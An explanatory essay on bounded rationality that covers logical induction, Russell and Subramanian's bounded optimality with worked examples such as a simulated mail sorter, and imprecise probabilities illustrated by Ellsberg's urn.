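I. J. Good, a statistician who had recognised the problem by 1950, later proposed adding an accomplice who knows the digit but keeps it to himself. The bettor can then give each of the ten answers 10% without breaking the axioms, because she is now uncertain about what the accomplice knows, which is an ordinary fact about a person rather than a mathematical one. But this helps her little once she begins to calculate. To connect her partial results about π with the accomplice's answer, she needs the kind of reasoning that the axioms assume she has already finished.

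Other theorists keep omniscience as the ideal and measure how far a reasoner falls short of it. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed an index of incoherence to do this. The size of a guaranteed loss illustrates the idea. The bettor with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain was sure to lose 20 cents, but with 0.51 in each she would lose only 2 cents. Such an index makes it possible to reason with imperfect credences, but every doubt about a theorem is still a fault by this measure. Savage, however, thought that some departures from the theory were "even laudable".

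Another approach is to change what counts as a possible outcome. Bruno de Finetti suggested admitting only states that someone could verify by a finite procedure. Peter Walley discussed "apparently possible" events, which include everything the agent has not yet found inconsistent with its information. By that rule, all ten digits remain possible until the bettor computes the answer. This matches how people would bet on π, but it does not specify what probabilities the digits should have. Proposals such as Ian Hacking's in 1967, which suspend the rule about implications until someone proves the implication, do not specify them either.

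### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to fill this gap with an imaginary market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence on day *n* is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences over time. On day *n*, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices so far, and their running time on day *n* can grow at most polynomially in *n*.

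A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. To state this exactly, let *D<sub>n</sub>* be the list on day *n*. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and *PC*(*D<sub>n</sub>*) is the set of worlds that make everything on the list true and treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is the trade on day *i*, including the cash that changed hands, then the trader exploits the market when the set of values

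$$\left\{ W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \in PC(D_n) \right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover lists the sentence on day 10, the most the trader could lose was the $4.50 it had spent by day 9. From day 10 the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved. If "A or B" is a theorem, a trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5 on holdings worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B is provable.

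The logical induction criterion answers Eells's objection by weakening the Dutch book test. A bookie who knows one digit of π can still take 90 cents from a logical inductor. The inductor fails the test only if some efficient strategy makes unlimited profit while risking a limited amount.

The team also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the polynomial-time traders and admits one more each day. It limits each trader's losses to a fixed budget and combines the traders into one, giving less weight to those later in the list. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the combined trader will gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, whichever sentences are true. Those gains add up to at most $1, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader in it.

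Such prices exist because traders must respond to prices gradually. For example, a sentence can refer to its own price and be true exactly when that price is below 50 cents. A share in it pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. If it has to switch gradually, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once, and the algorithm finds a close enough set of prices by brute-force search.

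### Following the price of a digit

We can see how a price develops by looking at digits that the theorem prover will not reach for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues choose these digits with the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the position of the fourth digit in their sequence is already too large to write out in full. Sentence *n* is the claim that the *n*th of these digits is a 7, which is easy to write down but very slow to check.

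At first the price can be anything, and the algorithm gives 0 to sentences it hasn't yet considered. Suppose it later keeps pricing new sentences in the sequence at 6 cents. A trader can buy shares in them, wait for the prover to compute the digits, and then buy more. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader gains an average of 4 cents a share and can repeat this forever. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price of sentence *n* on day *n* must approach 10 cents as *n* grows. Once the prover reaches a digit, the price of that digit's sentence moves towards $1 or 0.

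Similar reasoning applies to the ten sentences that give the possible values of one digit. If their prices added up to $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each and be sure of keeping 5 cents. The sum therefore approaches $1 as *n* grows, long before anyone knows which digit is right.

The 10% figure assumes that traders have no method, even one that uses the market's own prices, for picking out digits of π that are 7 more or less often than one time in ten. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

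### What the proofs cover

The team showed that this one criterion implies ten properties that earlier writers had wanted in a mathematical reasoner. The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the probability axioms, with $1 for every theorem. A simple program could also price theorems correctly in the limit, by giving every sentence $0 and changing it to $1 when a proof appeared. More impressively, if some fast method generates true statements whose proofs are very long, a logical inductor learns to price new ones near $1 as they appear, before their proofs are found. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

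Haim Gaifman wanted a reasoner to approach certainty in a general law as it checked more instances. Logical inductors lack this property because no computable method can have it and also have coherent beliefs in the limit. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true but unprovable, a logical inductor will never approach certainty in it, no matter how many even numbers it checks.

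All these guarantees concern the long run, and nobody can calculate how long that is. Suppose a program could give a deadline for any sentence and any margin, such that if the sentence is a theorem, its price is always within the margin of $1 after the deadline. The price of a non-theorem settles below $1, so for a small enough margin it would be outside the margin at some point after the deadline. One could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by checking prices after the deadlines while also searching for a proof, but no program can do this for every sentence.

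The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. A logical inductor with all its prices set to 0 on day 23 would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper by asking how much Yitang Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes should raise a mathematician's confidence in the twin prime conjecture. Their criterion doesn't settle this, because it is compatible with any credence she might have today.

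The theory supports Savage's bettor in assigning a credence of about 10% to each possible digit without computing anything, but it doesn't address whether computing the digit would be worth the effort. The team acknowledges that its algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about.

### Testing hypotheses by their rewards

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer focus on choice in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. For each one, it picks an option, estimates the option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory requires that the agent's estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the long run, and that the agent test any hypothesis that keeps promising more than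 the agent expects. The agent may keep ignoring such a hypothesis only if, in those tests, the rewards fall further and further behind what the hypothesis promised.

Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 0.05 each day or bet on a new remote digit of π, winning 1 if it is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.5. After 100 tests it has promised a total of 50, but the bets have returned about 10, and the gap keeps growing, so the agent can dismiss it. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.09. The bets return slightly more than that on average, so the agent cannot dismiss this hypothesis and must come to expect at least 0.09 itself. Since the agent may not overestimate its rewards in the long run, it must then earn that much. The sure 0.05 is not enough, so it must learn to bet. If the sure reward were 0.15, it would learn to take that instead, and it needs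 no credence about π in either case.

This partly meets Savage's request. If the agent has the option of paying to compute the digit, the cost reduces its reward, and it can learn from experience whether paying is worthwhile. The theory also covers games in which other players predict the agent. Omniscience causes contradictions in these games, because an omniscient agent could work out its own choice and then do the opposite.

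To learn, the agent has to follow advice that may turn out to be bad. That is tolerable for small, repeated bets, but the guarantees again apply only to the long run. They offer little to someone who faces a decision only once, and no protection against a test that does irreversible harm.

### Guidance for real reasoners

Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. No computer can carry out that method, but its basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accurate predictions and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that their traders will prove similarly useful, because a trader can correct an inconsistency without having any opinion on the question.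 If "A" and "not not A" have different prices, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other, whatever A means.

Some of the results read as sensible advice for people, such as to bet on an unknown digit at its base rate and to trust someone whose conjectures have usually turned out true. Most people would accept this advice without a theorem, though it is interesting that one criterion yields all of it. The theory is less informative about how a reasoner should update its credences from one day to the next. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

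For AI, the main doubt is whether gradient-based learning can approximate logical induction. Nearly all modern machine-learning systems learn by adjusting many numbers in small steps, each in the direction that reduces error. This works only if small changes in the numbers make small changes in the result. Prices in a logical inductor's market vary smoothly, but the traders are separate programs, and changing one symbol in a program may make it useless. It is hard to see what smooth version of the algorithm would keep its guarantees. If there isn't one, a machine with no built-in logical inductor might handle logic better by learning which calculations to carry out in its own workspace.

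In the long run, a logical inductor's present estimates agree with the expected values it assigns to its later estimates. Similarly, programs that learn games by gradient descent often adjust their estimate of a position towards the estimate they make a few moves later. This is at least one resemblance to build on, but a logical inductor gets its guarantees by including every polynomial-time trader, while gradient descent only makes small changes to the system it already has.

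## Rationality as a property of programs

Savage wanted a theory of choice that accounted for the time and effort that thinking takes, and logical induction does not provide one. Designers of AI systems also need such a theory, because a machine can find the right action too late for it to be useful. Some have proposed judging the program that produces an agent's actions, rather than individual actions or pieces of reasoning. Russell and Subramanian, who imagined the chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, developed this proposal mathematically and compared it with three older notions of rationality.

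### Four notions of rationality

A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived so far. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time and the situation may change before the agent has finished.

A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was best when it started thinking. According to Russell and Subramanian, most theoretical work in AI had aimed to build such agents. Researchers designed a system that would find the right answer in principle, then tried to speed it up. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end is calculatively rational, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to move. Russell and Subramanian suspected that such designs are poor starting points for practical programs, but admitted they had no proof.

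A metalevel rational agent also chooses what to compute. In 1971, I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality, as opposed to the ordinary "type I", and defined it as maximising expected utility while taking the costs of deliberation into account. A type II chess player with one minute per move would do the minute of analysis that leads to the best move. But finding that analysis can be harder than choosing a move, and it also takes time. Rough versions of the idea work well in practice, though nobody had shown that they were the best methods available. For example, chess programs use simple rules to limit how far ahead they look, and "anytime" algorithms keep an answer ready and improve it until interrupted.

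The fourth notion is bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run in the same environment. As with the chess computer, some program always meets this standard. The standard also suits designers, who control an agent's actions and computations only by writing its program.

### Reasoning about how long to reason

Type II rationality has a deeper problem than the effort of calculating. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, argues that standard decision theory seems never to recommend calculating when doing so itself lowers utility. Suppose a woman at a fork in the road can go left, with an expected utility of 8, go right, with an expected utility of 5, or first calculate both figures, which lowers her utility by 1. If she calculates, she will go left and end up with 7, so she does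 better to go left immediately. If she were unsure which way she would go after calculating, the expected utility of calculating would be a weighted average of 8 and 5, minus 1, which is still below 8.

This is useless advice for someone who doesn't know that left is worth 8. Schwarz connects the result to logical omniscience. An ideal Bayesian agent already knows the result of every calculation, so it has no reason to do one. Whether to calculate is a question only for a limited agent, and it is no longer clear that maximising expected utility is the right standard for her.

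Letting the woman choose between ways of deciding, such as calculating and trusting her instinct, doesn't solve the problem, because she then needs a way to make that choice. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes this regress in the economist John Conlisk's notation. If *P* is the original problem, let *F*(*P*) be the problem of solving *P* while accounting for the time and effort of thinking about it. Thinking about *F*(*P*) also takes time and effort, so the agent should solve *F*(*F*(*P*)), and so on without end. Most researchers stop at *F*(*P*) and assume that it is close enough.

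Theorists have looked for a non-arbitrary place to stop this regress. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) sets out what a solution requires, using the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the first problem, *D*<sub>0</sub>, the saver's only options are sums of money. *D*<sub>1</sub> adds ways of thinking about the sums, *D*<sub>2</sub> adds ways of choosing how to think, and the series continues in the same way. A solution must specify which of these problems the saver faces, show that it has a rational answer, and make it plausible that a person with limited abilities could face it.

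Barton Lipman proved in 1991 that such a ladder can converge to a limit that includes every option at every level. Philippe Mongin looked for conditions under which every rung above a certain level leads to the same action. These results may satisfy the first two requirements, but they do badly on the third, because people with little time to think do not face problems so far up the ladder. The limit typically lies beyond uncountably many rungs, and Thorstad points out that each rung takes more thought than the last while the benefits soon diminish.

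Bounded optimality avoids the regress by moving the choice outside the agent. The agent does not have to decide how long to think, because its program determines that, and someone else chose the program. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* similarly proposes that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer. As Das admits, the choice then falls to the designer, who is also a limited reasoner. But the designer only has to choose the program once, so if a better program takes $10,000 worth of work and then makes a million decisions, the work costs one cent per decision.

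### The formal definition

Russell and Subramanian's definition distinguishes what an agent does from the program that produces that behavior. An agent function *f* assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, the inputs the agent receives. The action can be to do nothing, so a chess player's agent function covers every second of the game, including the seconds the player spends thinking.

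An environment *E* consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that determines what the agent perceives. An architecture *M* is a machine that runs a program in discrete time steps. At each step, it takes the program, the current percept and the program's internal state, and produces an action and a new internal state. *L<sub>M</sub>* is the finite set of programs that *M* can run.

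Running program *l* on machine *M* produces an agent function. The same program can produce different agent functions on two machines, because its answers arrive sooner on the faster one. Many agent functions have no program that produces them on a given machine. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but it is feasible for *M* only if some program on *M* returns that output on time. Perfect chess is computable, but no real machine can play it within tournament time limits.

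To compare programs, let *U* assign a utility to each possible history of the environment, and let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the utility of the history that results when *l* runs on *M* in *E*. If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, she lists the possible ones as *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub> and so on, gives each *E<sub>i</sub>* a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and takes the average:

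$$\bar{V}(l,M) = \sum_i p_i \, V(l,M,E_i)$$

The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest average:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in L_M} \bar{V}(l,M)$$

Perfect rationality has the same formula, except that the maximum is over all agent functions, including those that no machine could produce. The utility function is part of the designer's problem, and the program need not contain it. A program could be bounded-optimal even if it looked up its moves in a table and never calculated an expected utility.

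Limiting the choice to programs can also change what counts as rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two unlimited players know how many rounds they will play, they defect in every round under the standard theory. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when players are machines with a limited number of internal states. In the simplest case, a machine with fewer states than there are rounds cannot count to the last round, so it cannot cooperate until then and defect at the end. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a result about bounded optimality with a limit on memory instead of speed.

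### Two rules on one machine

To illustrate the definition, suppose a right answer scores 10 points, minus 1 for every second the agent takes, and a wrong answer scores 0. The agent has a quick rule that is right 70% of the time and takes one second, and a slow rule that is right 95% of the time and takes four. The quick rule scores 0.70 × 9 = 6.3 on average, and the slow rule scores 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. The bounded-optimal program therefore uses the quick rule, even though the slow one is right more often.

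On a machine twice as fast, the quick rule takes half a second and the slow one takes two seconds. The quick rule then earns 0.70 × 9.5 = 6.65 and the slow one 0.95 × 8 = 7.6, so the slow rule is now better. The ranking changes once the machine is about 24% faster than the original.

Running both rules in turn wastes a second here, because the agent waits for the slow answer anyway, but it is a good idea if the agent doesn't know how long it has. Suppose a right answer is always worth 10, but the agent must answer when a signal comes, at a random moment in the first ten seconds, and gets nothing if it has no answer ready. If it runs the quick rule and then the slow one, the signal has a 40% chance of coming between the first and fifth seconds, when only the quick answer is ready, and a 50% chance of coming later. The program earns 0.4 × 7 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 7.55 on average, which is more than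 either rule earns alone.

| Program | Reward falls by 1 a second | Same, machine twice as fast | Random deadline, original machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 6.3 | 6.65 | 6.3 |
| Slow rule | 5.7 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Quick, then slow | 4.75 | 7.13 | 7.55 |

Russell and Subramanian proved general versions of these results for programs that consist of a sequence of rules. With a known deadline, the best program is the most accurate rule that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces utility by a fixed amount, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. With a random deadline, a sequence of several rules may be best, and there is always an optimal sequence that runs its rules in order of increasing quality.

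The quick rule is wrong 30% of the time, which raises the question of whether a wrong answer from the best program is rational. Simon thought that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, and most theorists of bounded rationality have followed him. Thorstad thinks this view is too simple and wants to assess a method separately from the choice it produces. He imagines a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference and meets a few other conditions. This may be a sensible way to find a room. But she could turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and then pay nearly $150 for one that is barely acceptable, a choice she would probably reverse if someone showed her both. Bounded optimality is compatible with assessing the two separately, since it ranks only programs, but it then doesn't determine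 whether the booking is rational.

### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian tested their results on a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postcode on each letter with a neural network and sends the letter to a bin. Larger networks read more accurately but take longer. When the next letter arrives, the machine must sort the current one using the best reading it has, or send it to a reject bin if it has none.

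The simulation had 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for *t* seconds had an accuracy of 1 − *e*<sup>−0.9*t*</sup>, which is 59% at one second and 99% at five. With 40 networks there are about a trillion possible sequences in order of increasing quality, but an algorithm can find the best one by building it up from the best shorter sequences.

The best sequence of networks and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better with no extra computing power. When letters came at less predictable intervals, the single network did worse, while the sequence did about as well as before. Running a short network first meant that the machine usually had some reading to act on when the next letter came early.

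The 7% depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed rather than measured on real networks. The winning program is also optimal only among sequences of those 40 networks. A sorter that used one network's partial results to help the next might do better, but their model doesn't include such sorters.

They also considered a designer who has to learn the rules and their accuracy from sample letters. Suppose each learned rule falls short of the best rule with the same running time by at most *ε*, and each estimate of accuracy is off by at most *ε<sub>q</sub>*. Then, with high probability, the program built from the learned rules falls short of the optimum by at most *ε* + 2*ε<sub>q</sub>*. If both errors are at most one percentage point, the loss is at most three percentage points. For some kinds of rules, the number of samples required grows only polynomially as the designer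 tightens these limits. The theorem holds only if future letters resemble the sample, a condition Russell and Subramanian considered too restrictive for many real cases.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Finding the best program for a specific machine is seldom practical. Computer scientists who study algorithms face a similar problem and usually ignore constant factors. They care whether a sorting method's running time grows with the square of the length of the list, but not whether one of its steps takes twice as long as it needs to.

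Russell and Subramanian defined a weaker standard on this model. Let *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest value that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*, and let *kM* be the same machine made *k* times faster. Program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if

$$\exists k, n_0 \;\; \forall l', n: \quad n > n_0 \Rightarrow V^*(l,kM,n) \ge V^*(l',M,n)$$

With some fixed speed-up, *l* does at least as well as any rival running on the original machine, in every environment above a certain complexity. Another version uses average values instead of the lowest ones.

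By the average version, the slow rule in the earlier example meets the standard for the original machine. It earns only 5.7 there, but on a machine 20% faster it would earn slightly more than the quick rule's 6.3. The quick rule fails the standard for the machine that is twice as fast, because the best program on that machine earns 7.6 and the quick rule could earn at most 7 even if it took no time. A program can therefore meet the standard if it is a little slow, but not if it would fall short at any speed.

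A single program can meet this standard under many kinds of time pressure. The designer takes good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and runs them in that order. Suppose the best program for the true deadline takes *t* seconds. The first deadline in the sequence that is at least *t* is less than 2*t*, and the programs up to and including that one take less than 4*t* in total. On a machine four times as fast, they finish within *t* seconds, so a fourfold increase in speed makes up for not knowing how much time the agent will have. The combined program still needs a signal that time is up, or a level of quality at which to stop.

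The definition places no limit on *k*, so a program could satisfy it and still be useless because it needed a machine a billion times faster. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with programs that satisfy the definition unless *k* were enormous, but that is a practical judgement that does not follow from the theorem.

### Dependence on the machine

Computability does not depend on the details of the computer. A Turing machine with a tape that is endless in one direction can compute the same functions as one with a tape that is endless in both. Bounded optimality does depend on such details. In the two-rule example, a 24% increase in speed changed the best program, and a program written for one operating system may not run on another. Critics who hope for a general theory of intelligence conclude that the best program for a given machine would mostly reflect the machine and reveal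 little about intelligence.

Russell and Subramanian hoped that the asymptotic definition would remove much of this dependence on the machine. They speculated that good designs would stay the same over a fairly wide range of speeds and sizes, provided the machine was not so small that minor changes mattered or so powerful that it could compute the ideal choice. They did not prove this. The definition also accommodates differences in speed or memory more easily than differences in the kind of machine.

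Another reply is that the dependence is correct. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) treats a verdict of rationality as the conditional claim that an agent is doing the best it can, given its limits and what it means for things to go well for it. An engineer with a particular computer wants that kind of answer. The prospects for a general theory depend more on whether anyone can prove results that hold for whole classes of machines. The rule about running networks in order of quality is one such result, since it holds whatever the networks are. It is useful for scheduling, but much narrower than what the critics wanted.

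### Where the tasks come from

The formula also requires a probability for each environment, and the best program can depend on these probabilities. Suppose the quick rule is right only 40% of the time on some harder problems, while the slow rule is still right 95% of the time. On the original machine, the quick rule earns 3.6 on the hard problems and 6.3 on the others, and the slow rule earns 5.7 on both. The slow rule becomes the better program if more than about 22% of the problems are hard, but no calculation can determine how many will be hard.

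Das regards this as one of two main gaps in the theory. He imagines an agent called Mary who must make 100 yes-or-no predictions and earns a point for each correct one. She learns the right answer after every prediction. A full Bayesian calculation would take too long, so she has to use one of the many practical learning methods. None of them is clearly best across all kinds of data. Which one she should use depends on the data she will see, and her designer may be wrong about that.

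His answer is to evaluate agents on the problems they would face in real-world use, with tests that are as realistic as possible. This is sensible, but it replaces the designer's invented distribution with a sample that may not resemble future problems. Das adds that an agent with many tasks may have to do each one worse than a specialist with the same resources. Testing it on only one task could therefore make a good general program look bad.

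### Finding the best program

The other gap is that finding the bounded-optimal program may be intractable. John Binder showed in 1994 that even for the mail sorter, if letters can arrive according to any distribution, an algorithm that can only look up the distribution's values one at a time will sometimes need exponentially many lookups to find the best sequence. Fast methods can get as close to the best sequence as the designer likes, but only because the mail sorter's programs are so simple. Das expects that designers of agents that can run arbitrary programs will usually be unable to find the best program, or to recognise it if they did find it.

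Appealing to evolution or learning does not obviously help. Icard discusses arguments by Iris van Rooij, Patricia Rich and others that if a problem is intractable for a designer, we cannot expect natural selection to solve it either. He replies that bounded optimality is a standard that an observer applies from outside. The agent does not have to look for the best program, and often does better not to deliberate at all. On this view, bounded optimality can remain a standard even if no agent meets it, but it loses part of its original appeal, which was that a designer could meet it.

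Das proposes using the best known program, the one we would choose if we had to let a machine control our behaviour. He accepts that this means relying on good scientific and engineering practice instead of proof. The formula is still useful because it ranks any two programs even when nobody can find the maximum. A designer can run both on the same machine and the same sample of tasks and keep the one that scores higher, though she may never learn how far it is from the optimum.

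### Measuring the costs

Bounded optimality has an exact definition, but a designer can't apply it without facts about a particular machine and its environment. She has to measure how long each rule takes, how often it is right and how often each kind of task comes up. She also has to decide what counts as success.

The cost of thinking is often the hardest of these quantities to pin down. Icard writes the value of a program *π* as

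$$V(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$$

where *U* is how well the program does at its task and *C* is what it costs to run. The cost of using a resource is the value of whatever else the agent could have done with it. If a designer can list all the alternatives, she can compare them directly and doesn't need *C* at all. But time and energy have too many uses to list. Researchers therefore count something they can measure, such as seconds or units of energy, and multiply it by a conversion factor.

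The factor can determine which program is best. Suppose the agent from the earlier example earns 10 for a right answer and now loses *c* for every second, whether or not it is right. On the original machine, the quick rule is worth 7 − *c* and the slow rule 9.5 − 4*c*, so the slow rule is better when *c* is below about 0.83 and the quick rule is better when it is above. An observer who could choose *c* afterwards could make either rule look optimal. Researchers often estimate the factor from an agent's behaviour, and Icard points out that they must then apply the same factor to every program they compare, which limits how much they can explain away.

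## Imprecise beliefs and decisions made with them

To find the best program for a machine, a designer needs a probability for every environment the machine might face, but she often has no good way to choose these probabilities. She can instead use a set of probability distributions. Some philosophers and statisticians think that rational beliefs often take this form. Some AI researchers think that learning machines need such sets because the world contains other agents as complex as the machines themselves.

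### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist, published the best-known example in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. A player chooses between a ticket that pays €100 if the ball is red and one that pays €100 if it is black. She then chooses between a ticket that pays €100 if the ball is red or yellow and one that pays €100 if it is black or yellow.

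Many people take red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, which nobody who maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution would do. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, taking red requires *r* > *b*, but taking "black or yellow" requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which means *b* > *r*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the pattern as a robust finding for many experimental subjects, though some experiments suggest that it is rarer than researchers usually assume.

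A credal set can represent what the player knows. This is a closed convex set of probability distributions: it contains every mixture of its members, and it includes its own boundary. For the urn, writing each distribution as the probabilities of red, black and yellow, it is

$$C = \left\{ \left(\tfrac{1}{3},\; b,\; \tfrac{2}{3}-b\right) : 0 \le b \le \tfrac{2}{3} \right\}$$

Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities* that whatever holds for every distribution in the set holds for the person's beliefs. The player's credence in red is ⅓ because every member of *C* gives red that probability. Some members of *C* make black likelier than yellow and others don't, so she has no opinion on whether black is likelier.

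The lower expectation of a bet *f* is its expected payment under the least favourable distribution in the set:

$$\underline{E}_C[f] = \min_{p \in C} \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, f(\omega)$$

where *ω* runs over the possible outcomes. The upper expectation uses the most favourable distribution instead. For a bet on black, the worst case is that the urn has no black balls and the best is that it has 60.

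| €100 if the ball is | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | €33.33 | €33.33 |
| Black | €0 | €66.67 |
| Red or yellow | €33.33 | €100 |
| Black or yellow | €66.67 | €66.67 |

A player who compares lower expectations prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as many people do.

The table also shows why we need the full set of distributions, which records how the probabilities of the colours are connected, rather than a separate range for each colour. A ticket on black has an expected value of €0 in the worst case, and so does a ticket on yellow. But a person who holds both has an expected €66.67 whatever the proportion of black to yellow, because every distribution that makes black less likely makes yellow more likely by the same amount.

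People's choices do not prove that they have credal sets. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that players treat the urn as they would a bet from a stranger, and suspect that whoever offers a ticket on black has arranged for the urn to hold few black balls. A player with that suspicion could have precise probabilities and still make the usual choices.

### Two reasons for imprecision

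A person may lack a precise credence because her evidence does not single one out. She may also lack one because she cannot do the calculation that would give it, and only this second case is a matter of bounded rationality.

Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce all argue that some evidence calls for imprecise beliefs. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) collects statements of this view before attacking it. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. There seems to be no exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga stresses that a faster computer or a better brain would not help, because the evidence itself does not determine one. Similarly, no calculation will reveal how many of the balls in the urn are black.

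In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) makes this case for harder questions, such as whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might hold back only the careful developers. Someone can think hard about many such considerations and still find no reason to weigh them one way rather than another. DiGiovanni's claim is that any exact credence would then be arbitrary, not that she has one she can't identify or would reach one with more thought. He concedes that the exact boundaries of a credal set are arbitrary too, but thinks a set is less arbitrary than a single number.

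In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton thinks that reaction already commits them to some imprecision. One of his readers replied that 0.5 is just as precise, since both are single numbers. On this view, the long decimal is silly only because it suggests the friend has far more information about the rain than anyone could have.

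The regulator in Liu's proof has the computational kind of imprecision. The probability that the drug is dangerous is 0.4 + 0.2*z*, where *z* is a share she can't compute. If she can establish only that *z* lies between 0 and 1, her credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. But there is a correct number, which she could find with unlimited computing power. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that people may fall short of it because their computing power is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that her argument shows only that imprecision sometimes comes from limited computing power.

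The source of the imprecision affects which choices are defensible. The philosopher Katie Steele points out that if one distribution in the set is right and the player can't identify it, rational choices must fit at least one member of the set. The usual choices in Ellsberg's problem fit no distribution in the set, so anyone who defends those choices as rational has to say that the evidence itself leaves the probability of black open.

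Joyce also appeals to the amount of evidence behind a belief. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and someone who has never seen it tossed may both have credence 0.5 in heads, though the first knows far more about the coin. Defenders of precise credences reply that the two people will revise their credences by different amounts after another toss. With a flat prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely, one more head moves the first person from 0.5 to about 0.505 and the second from 0.5 to about 0.667. This reply represents the difference in evidence well, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin, as many people do.

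Precise beliefs can also lead to an imprecise one. Suppose an engineer puts the probability that a pump works at 0.7 and the probability that its valve works at 0.6, but doesn't know how the two are connected. The probability that both work could be as low as 0.3, if they never fail at the same time, or as high as 0.6, if the pump works whenever the valve does. If she chose a single number, she would be assuming a connection that she has no evidence for.

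### Two decision rules

Under the maximality rule, an agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set. The agent may choose any option as long as it doesn't prefer another one to it. A bet on red is better than a bet on black if the urn has fewer than 30 black balls and worse if it has more, so the player may take either. Raising the prize for red to €101 wouldn't change this. She has a preference gap, like the woman with the egg and the album. Maximality therefore allows the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem, but also the opposite ones.

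Under worst-case maximisation, an agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989. It ranks every pair of options, but it conflicts with a principle closely related to independence. Adding the same prize for yellow to the bets on red and on black turns them into the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and reverses the player's preference.

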